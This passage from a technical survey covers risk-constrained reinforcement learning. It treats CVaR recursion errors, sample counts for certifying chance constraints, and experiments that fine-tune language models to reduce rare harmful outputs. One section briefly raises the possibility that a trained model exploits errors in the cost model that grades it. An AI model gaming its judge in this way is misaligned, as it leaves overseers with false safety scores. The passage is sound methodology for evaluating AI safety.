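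*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the recursion can give the wrong answer no matter how finely it divides the range of tail fractions. In the paper's example, the tail is the 50% of runs with the lowest rewards. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives −50 with probability 40% and 100 otherwise.

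Under the safe action, the worst half of runs return 0. Under the risky action, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and a further 30% that return 10, so the tail average is (0.2 · (−50) + 0.3 · 10) / 0.5 = −14. The safe action is therefore best, with a CVaR of 0.

The recursion treats the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent, who chooses what share of the tail lies in state 1. For a fixed policy, the lowest value the opponent can achieve is exactly the CVaR. The table gives the value for three possible shares.

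| Share of the tail in state 1 | Safe action | Risky action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The correct calculation takes the lowest value in each action's column, 0 and −14, and then the higher of the two, 0. The recursion lets the agent choose its action after the opponent has chosen the share, so it takes the lowest value in the last column, 4, which is a CVaR that no policy achieves. The two actions are tied at that share, so the recursion gives no reason to avoid the risky one, whose true CVaR is −14.

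In a second example from Hau and colleagues, the recursion computes a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. Changing one of the payoffs can make this loss arbitrarily large. The error always overstates payoffs, so a designer who relied on the recursion to enforce a safety limit could accept a policy that breaks the limit.

The result contradicts a claim by Ding and Feinberg, whose method for recovering an optimal policy depends on the recursion giving the right optimal values. It doesn't affect calculations for a fixed policy, such as the one for the unreliable pump, where the agent has no choices to make. A designer can therefore detect the error by computing the CVaR of the selected policy separately. Tracking the accumulated cost for each η also remains correct. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar recursion works for VaR,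 because splitting the tail and choosing the action are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter.

### Learning the model from samples

All these calculations assume known transition probabilities. Lu and Yi study how many samples a learner needs to find a good policy under a chance constraint when it doesn't know them. Their starting point is a recursion for the probability of a violation. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that the total cost will exceed the budget, given state s and remaining budget b at time t. If the policy takes action a there, then

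q(s, b, t) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a), t + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a plant can have one more spill without exceeding its limit, has two hours left, and has a 10% chance of a spill in each hour. With one hour left, q is 0.1 if there was a spill in the first hour and 0 if there wasn't. With two hours left, q is therefore 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.01.

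The learner samples every action in every state equally often and works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the results. At each step of the recursion, it uses the consistent probabilities that make a violation most likely. With high confidence, the result is an upper bound on the true violation probability. The bound holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for the one the optimiser picks after seeing the data. Testing each policy separately would either not guarantee this or need many more samples.

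Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is

(number of state-action pairs) · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

Here γ is the discount factor, ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and ρ is a safety margin in the violation probability. The first term comes from estimating reward and the second from establishing safety near the limit. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the terms are 4 million and 1 million per pair, not counting the omitted factors. Lu and Yi also prove that, apart from those factors, no learner can do better in the worst case.

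They conclude that a chance constraint can make computation harder without requiring more data. The reward term matches known results for problems with no constraint and for expectation constraints that allow small violations. The comparison is less clear for the safety term, because results for strict expectation constraints use a different measure of the margin.

The theorem also leaves out the hard computation, which is finding a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the test. It assumes a planning oracle that does this and sets no limit on how long the oracle takes. It requires that each action lead to only a few possible next states and that the learner know the maximum number in advance. A gauge with thousands of possible readings could violate the limit on next states. The guarantee covers only policies without random choices, and it compares the result with the best policy that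 keeps a margin of ρ, not with the best policy overall.

In a simulated power network with a battery, a learner with a chance constraint found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per state-action pair. With fewer samples, it chose more cautious policies. A learner with an expectation constraint never returned a policy, even with 10,000 samples per pair. But its limit came from Markov's inequality and was stricter than the chance constraint, so the experiment doesn't show that expectation constraints need more data in general.

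### How many histories does it take to check a policy?

An evaluator can check a finished policy without any model by running it repeatedly and having the judge score each history. The counts below assume that the histories are independent and are generated under the conditions in which the agent will work. They apply to the judge's scores, whether or not those scores are correct.

Suppose the requirement is P(S ≥ τ) ≤ 0.01. If the true probability were above 1%, the chance of seeing no crossing in n histories would be below 0.99ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 histories without a crossing certify the requirement at 95% confidence. A tolerance of 0.1% takes 2,995. To allow one crossing at the 1% tolerance, an evaluator needs 473 histories, and to allow two, 628. The evaluator must choose the rule in advance, because adding histories after each crossing until the policy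 passes would give unsafe policies extra chances to pass.

A safe policy can easily fail a test that requires 299 histories without a crossing. A policy that crosses the threshold in 0.5% of histories has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that crosses in 0.1% has a 74% chance. An optimal policy often uses the whole 1% tolerance, in which case it would pass about 5% of the time. To pass the test, a designer therefore has to optimise under a stricter limit than the one to be certified. Even then, it takes roughly 2,500 histories to distinguish a policy that crosses in 0.5% of them from one that crosses in 1% with reasonable reliability.

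Testing many candidates also weakens the guarantee. If 20 policies each have a crossing probability just over 1%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% error rate among the 20 tests restores the guarantee but raises the number of histories needed per policy from 299 to 597.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average score for any distribution between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the average of n samples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound requires 14,979 samples, and halving ε quadruples that number.

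The evaluator needs fewer histories if the scores vary little. Under Bernstein's inequality, the bound becomes exp(−nε²/(2σ² + 2ε/3)), where σ² is the variance. Policy A, which scores 1 in 4% of histories, has a variance of 0.0384 and needs about 2,500 histories. Policy C, which scores 0.15 in 10%, needs about 320. The evaluator has to know an upper limit on the variance in advance or use some of the data to estimate it.

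Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the frequency of crossings, and estimating that frequency to within 0.01 takes the same 14,979 histories. The gap between 299 and 14,979 therefore doesn't mean that chance constraints are 50 times easier to check. Lu and Yi's validation rule for policies learned without a model also relies on estimating this frequency. It accepts a policy if the observed crossing frequency is at least ρ/2 below the tolerance. For ρ = 0.01 and one constraint, this takes 73,778 fresh runs at 95% confidence. With that many runs, the rule reliably accepts any policy whose true crossing probability is at least ρ below the tolerance.

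The test needs only 299 histories because it requires the best possible result, which can also certify the other requirements. If all 299 histories score exactly 0, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the policy's histories score above 0. Since no score exceeds 1, the average is at most 0.01 and the CVaR over the worst 5% is at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

### Estimating CVaR from a few bad histories

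With α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate from 300 histories is the average of the worst 15. The other 285 only help determine which histories belong in the tail.

The minimisation formula gives a bound on the true CVaR. If the evaluator fixes η before collecting the data, for instance from an earlier batch, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of the hinge, which lies between 0 and 1 − η. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

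CVaR_α(S) ≤ η + (1/α) · [ sample average of (S − η)+ + (1 − η) · √(ln(1/ζ)/(2n)) ].

For 300 histories, 95% confidence and η = 0, the last term adds 1.41 to the bound. The bound is then useless, because the CVaR can't exceed 1. Dividing by α makes the margin 20 times as large as it is for the average score.

| Quantity, with η = 0 for CVaR | Margin | Histories needed |
|---|---|---|
| E[S] or P(S ≥ τ) | 0.01 | 14,979 |
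| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.2 | 14,979 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.1 | 59,915 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.01 | about 6 million |

These figures are pessimistic, because the hinge is 0 for most histories when η is near the VaR. If at most 5% of histories score above η, the variance of the hinge is at most 0.05. Bernstein's inequality then gives a margin of 0.1 with about 12,400 histories instead of 59,915.

Rare extreme scores make all three estimates unstable. Suppose a policy scores 1 in 0.5% of histories and 0 in the rest. Its average score and its probability of crossing any threshold above 0 are both 0.005, and its CVaR is 0.1. An evaluator with 300 histories would get the following estimates.

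| Extreme scores in the sample | Chance of this | Estimate of E[S] and P(S ≥ τ) | Estimate of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 34% | 0.0033 | 0.067 |
| Two | 25% | 0.0067 | 0.133 |
| Three or more | 19% | 0.01 or more | 0.2 or more |

A single extreme history moves the CVaR estimate 20 times as far as it moves the average or the crossing frequency, but it takes up the same share of each limit, one third, if the CVaR limit is 0.2 and the limit on either of the others is 0.01. The estimates differ in reliability when the extreme scores vary. If the rare score is 0.6 in some runs and 1 in others, the crossing frequency for τ = 0.5 depends only on how many extreme runs are in the sample, while the average and the CVaR also depend on which ones are.

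The CVaR estimate also tends to be too low, because it uses the η that gives the smallest value for the sample, and that value is never more than the sample's value at the true VaR. If a policy scores 1 in exactly 5% of histories, its CVaR is 1, but the estimate from 300 histories averages about 0.90. The estimate is below 1 when fewer than 15 of the histories score 1, but stays at 1 when more than 15 do.

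The highest score in the sample gives a bound without this bias. If M is the highest score in 299 histories, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all histories score above M. The worst 5% therefore averages at most

(0.01 · 1 + 0.04 · M) / 0.05 = 0.2 + 0.8M.

If ordinary work scores up to 0.05 and nothing in the sample scores higher, the bound is 0.24. To lower it to 0.2, the evaluator needs 378 histories with no score above 0.05. This is far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires, but one extreme score in the sample raises M to 1 and makes the bound useless.

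## What happens in experiments when only the constraint is changed?

The ideal experiment would keep the agent, task, judge and optimiser the same and change only the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues came closest to this with language models. They trained models under seven weightings of one learned judge's scores, including the plain average, an approximation of VaR, and CVaR.

### One judge, seven weightings

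The experiment started from Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, after some training to follow instructions. A reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harm, both trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. The cost has no fixed range, can be negative, and averages about 0 for the starting model.

The training method, RAD, maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its constraint, a relaxed form of stochastic dominance, requires the weighted cost reductions relative to the starting model to total at least 10. At each training step, the program samples two responses to each prompt and pools their costs to estimate the cost distribution of the model being trained. If the total reduction is too low, the program gives the constraint more influence over later steps.

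The baseline was Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues that limits the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues set its limit at −10, so that it also required the average cost to be 10 below the starting model's. The table shows means and standard deviations over three training runs. In the last two columns, a positive number means a lower cost than the baseline's.

| Weighting | Share rated safe | Average cost against baseline | Cost under own weighting against baseline |
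|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 |
| VaR | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 |

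The last four weightings give gradually more weight to worse responses. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses safe, compared with 93% of the baseline's and 97% with CVaR weighting. CVaR weighting therefore cut unsafe responses from the baseline's 7% to 3%. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baseline, but the means for uniform and VaR weighting are lower than the baseline's.

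### A better tail and a worse average

The CVaR-weighted model had a higher average cost than the baseline but a lower cost in the worst 10% of responses. The sizes of the two differences, −12.54 and +56.61, may not be comparable because the weights used to calculate them don't add up to 1. Ratios under a single weighting avoid this problem.

Compared with the starting model, the baseline lowered the average cost by 138.51 and the CVaR-weighted model lowered it by 126.84, or 92% as much. Under the CVaR weighting, the CVaR-weighted model lowered the cost by 139.83, which was 56.61 more than the baseline, so the baseline's reduction was about 83, or 60% as much. The CVaR-weighted model therefore gave up a small part of the average improvement for a large improvement in the tail.

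The gap might be smaller for a judge whose scores can't be negative, because the learned cost lets very safe responses offset very harmful ones in the baseline's average.

### Was it the constraint?

Safe RLHF and RAD differ in more than their constraints. Safe RLHF, the baseline, trains an extra network, called a critic, to help estimate how good a response is, while RAD compares two responses to the same prompt. Either this difference or the difference in constraints could affect the results.

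RAD with uniform weighting is a partial control, because it uses RAD's optimiser but weights the whole distribution equally, as an average does. Its average cost and its share of safe responses were both close to the baseline's, which suggests the new optimiser alone didn't produce the CVaR result. But the uniform runs varied much more than the baseline's, so the control is weak.

Comparing RAD's own weightings removes the difference in optimisers. CVaR weighting gives 97% safe responses and uniform weighting gives 92%, but this five-point gap is no larger than the standard deviation of the uniform runs, and there were only three of them. Uniform weighting lowered the average cost by more, 147.12 against 126.84, as one would expect. The CVaR of the uniformly weighted model would be the most useful number for this comparison, but the published figures measure each model only by the plain average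 and by its own weighting.

The VaR-weighted model was no better than the baseline even on its own measure, and it reduced average cost only about half as much. This fits the theory, since VaR gives no weight to the responses beyond its quantile. But the result varied widely between runs, and the training used a bell-shaped band of weights around the quantile instead of the quantile alone, so this wasn't an exact test of VaR.

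Using the same margin of 10 for every weighting doesn't make the constraints equally strict, either. If the weights add up to 1, a model can meet the margin under CVaR weighting by lowering the worst 10% of its costs by 10 each, which lowers the average cost by only 1. Uniform weighting requires lowering the average by 10.

RAD's constraint doesn't count the positions where the new model's costs are higher than the starting model's, so it guarantees a lower risk only if those increases, weighted in the same way, total less than the margin of 10. The measured differences subtract the increases, so they don't depend on this condition. They were positive on average against the starting model for all seven weightings, so the risk that each weighting measures fell in these experiments.

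### A second judge

Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train and grade the models, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting its errors. They therefore also used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model not used in training, chose the less harmful response in each pair. The results against Safe RLHF were as follows.

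| Weighting | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| VaR | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The CVaR-weighted model won slightly more often than it lost, but the 3.7-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either rate. Power and exponential weighting had clearer leads. VaR weighting, which came last according to the cost model, also had more wins than losses, so the two judges rank the weightings differently. Win rates measure only how often a response is less harmful, not by how much, but the argument for CVaR depends on rare responses that are much worse than the rest.

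According to the reward model, the extra safety came with less helpful responses than the baseline's under the CVaR, VaR and linear weightings, while responses under the other four were about as helpful. Wang, power and exponential weighting therefore look like better compromises, with 96% safe responses and no clear loss of helpfulness. But the CVaR-weighted model's safety didn't come only from its less helpful responses, since the cost model rated 96% of its responses safe where they were more helpful than the baseline's, and 98% where they were less helpful.

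### Narrow and wide tails

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Pythia-70M, a small language model, trained by one existing method with different tail fractions. These experiments use CVaR as the objective rather than as a constraint, so they show how the width of the tail affects training but not how CVaR trades off against a separate reward. Each number is an average over five runs, and higher is better in all three tasks.

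| Task and measure | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text, worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxic text, worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding harmful responses, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harmful responses, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |

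Only the film reviews show a trade-off. Training on the narrow tail improves the worst outputs there but worsens the broader average by 0.10, which is well within the standard deviation of about 0.25. In the other two tasks, the model trained on the narrow tail did better on both measures. If training had found the best policy for each objective, the model trained on the worst 90% should have done at least about as well over the worst 80%. Its training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the difference may come from the penalty for drifting from the original model, which the table leaves out.

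The film-review figures also need caution. The score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. But if the worst 20% of outputs average 0.29 and the worst 80% average 0.89, the 60% in between must average

(0.8 · 0.89 − 0.2 · 0.29) / 0.6 = 1.09.

Sampling noise or some unstated difference in the calculation must have affected at least one of these numbers.

"The worst 10%" also means different things in the two papers. Chittepu and colleagues pool the responses to all prompts and take the worst of them. Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt separately and average the results over prompts. Suppose a model scores 1 for harm on every response to 5% of prompts, and 0 on everything else. Over the worst 5%, the pooled CVaR is 1. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is only 0.05, the same as the plain average, because all responses to a given prompt score the same. A designer who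 worries about a few dangerous situations would need the pooled version.

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for each tail fraction, so they trained one model that takes the fraction as an input. Its results were close to those of models trained for a single fraction. In the harmful-response task, it scored 8.54 over the worst 20%, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that fraction. They leave open how to choose the fraction.

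### Robots and simulated vehicles

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) reports that in simulated control tasks, two existing CVaR methods violated their constraints less often than methods that limit expected cost. The methods also differ in how they learn, which could explain part of the result.

Both CVaR methods, and the one that Kim and Oh propose, also assume that the total cost of a run follows a normal distribution. CVaR then equals the average plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.06 times for the worst 5%). This formula can be far off for a judge's scores. Policy A, which scores 1 in 4% of histories and 0 in the rest, has an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.196. The formula gives a CVaR of 0.44, but the true value is 0.8, so A would pass a limit of 0.5 under a method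 that relies on the formula.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), Jiang, Mai and colleagues describe a method that could isolate the effect of the constraint, because an experimenter could switch constraints by changing only a reward penalty. The agent tracks its accumulated cost and loses reward if a run exceeds a limit. A fixed penalty for each such run corresponds to a chance constraint, while a penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to what they call a CVaR constraint. That constraint limits the average excess to some value β, which by the minimisation formula keeps the usual CVaR at or below the per-run limit plus β/α.

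Jiang and colleagues didn't run an experiment that changed only the constraint. They tested the expected-cost version in a grid with pits and on a simulated motorway, and the CVaR version in other driving tasks and against different competitors. In the grid, an agent had to reach a goal with an average cost of at most 2, while each pit cost between 1 and 1.5. Their agents met the limit after about 1,000 practice runs, while one competitor earned more reward but exceeded twice the permitted cost. In the CVaR test on merging traffic, their agent did slightly better than its competitor on average reward and average cost, but these averages don't show what happened in the tail. They ran no tests of the chance constraint, because they knew of no existing method to compare with.

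Comparing a constraint on the average with one on CVaR at the same limit is unfair even on the same task, because the CVaR constraint is always at least as strict. Among the four chemical-plant policies, a limit of 0.2 selects A when applied to the average and the much safer C when applied to CVaR, but a limit of 0.03 on the average also selects C. A researcher who tried only 0.2 would credit CVaR with an improvement that a tighter limit on the average could also produce. A fairer experiment would try many limits of each kind and compare the tail risk of policies that earn the same reward.

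### When bad outputs are too rare to learn from

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) compares methods in this way over a range of settings. It plots average return (the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model) against the probability that the reward falls below a threshold. The experiments change the training procedure instead of the constraint, but they show a difficulty that arises with any constraint on rare outcomes.

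Ordinary reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces bad outputs less often, so training rarely penalizes the ones that remain. The new method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs that the main model could plausibly produce, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them.

In the simplest test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, which are words or parts of words. With so few possible outputs, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of it producing a word from a list of offensive words. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe lowered it much further, but the average reward was nearly the same, so a limit on the average could not have distinguished these models.

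They repeated the comparison with two larger models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose outputs could have up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. RePULSe again gave a better trade-off where bad outputs were rare, and measuring the tail by CVaR instead of the threshold led to similar conclusions. RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model as the standard methods, because it used the other half of its samples to search for bad outputs. Its advantage depends on training the models until they have almost stopped improving. With a weaker penalty for drifting, the models were still improving when training ended, and the standard methods did much better because they had made twice as many updates.

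In a comparison between constraints, CVaR could likewise do poorly because the training data has too few bad examples, rather than because the constraint is weak.

### Whole histories

None of these experiments varies the constraint over a judge's scores for an agent's full history. The language-model studies score single responses, so there is little opportunity for some of the differences between constraints that develop over time. For example, an agent may cross the threshold early and then have no reason to limit further harm. The control studies add up costs step by step, so they don't cover a judge that reacts to a combination of events many steps apart.

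Long histories would also make the experiment compute-intensive. Zhao and colleagues could score 50,000 outputs for each trained version of their smaller model because each output was at most 20 tokens long. Distinguishing a policy that crosses a threshold in 0.5% of histories from one that crosses it in 1% takes roughly 2,500 histories per policy. With three constraints, five training runs for each and one choice of limits, the final evaluation alone would take 37,500 full histories.
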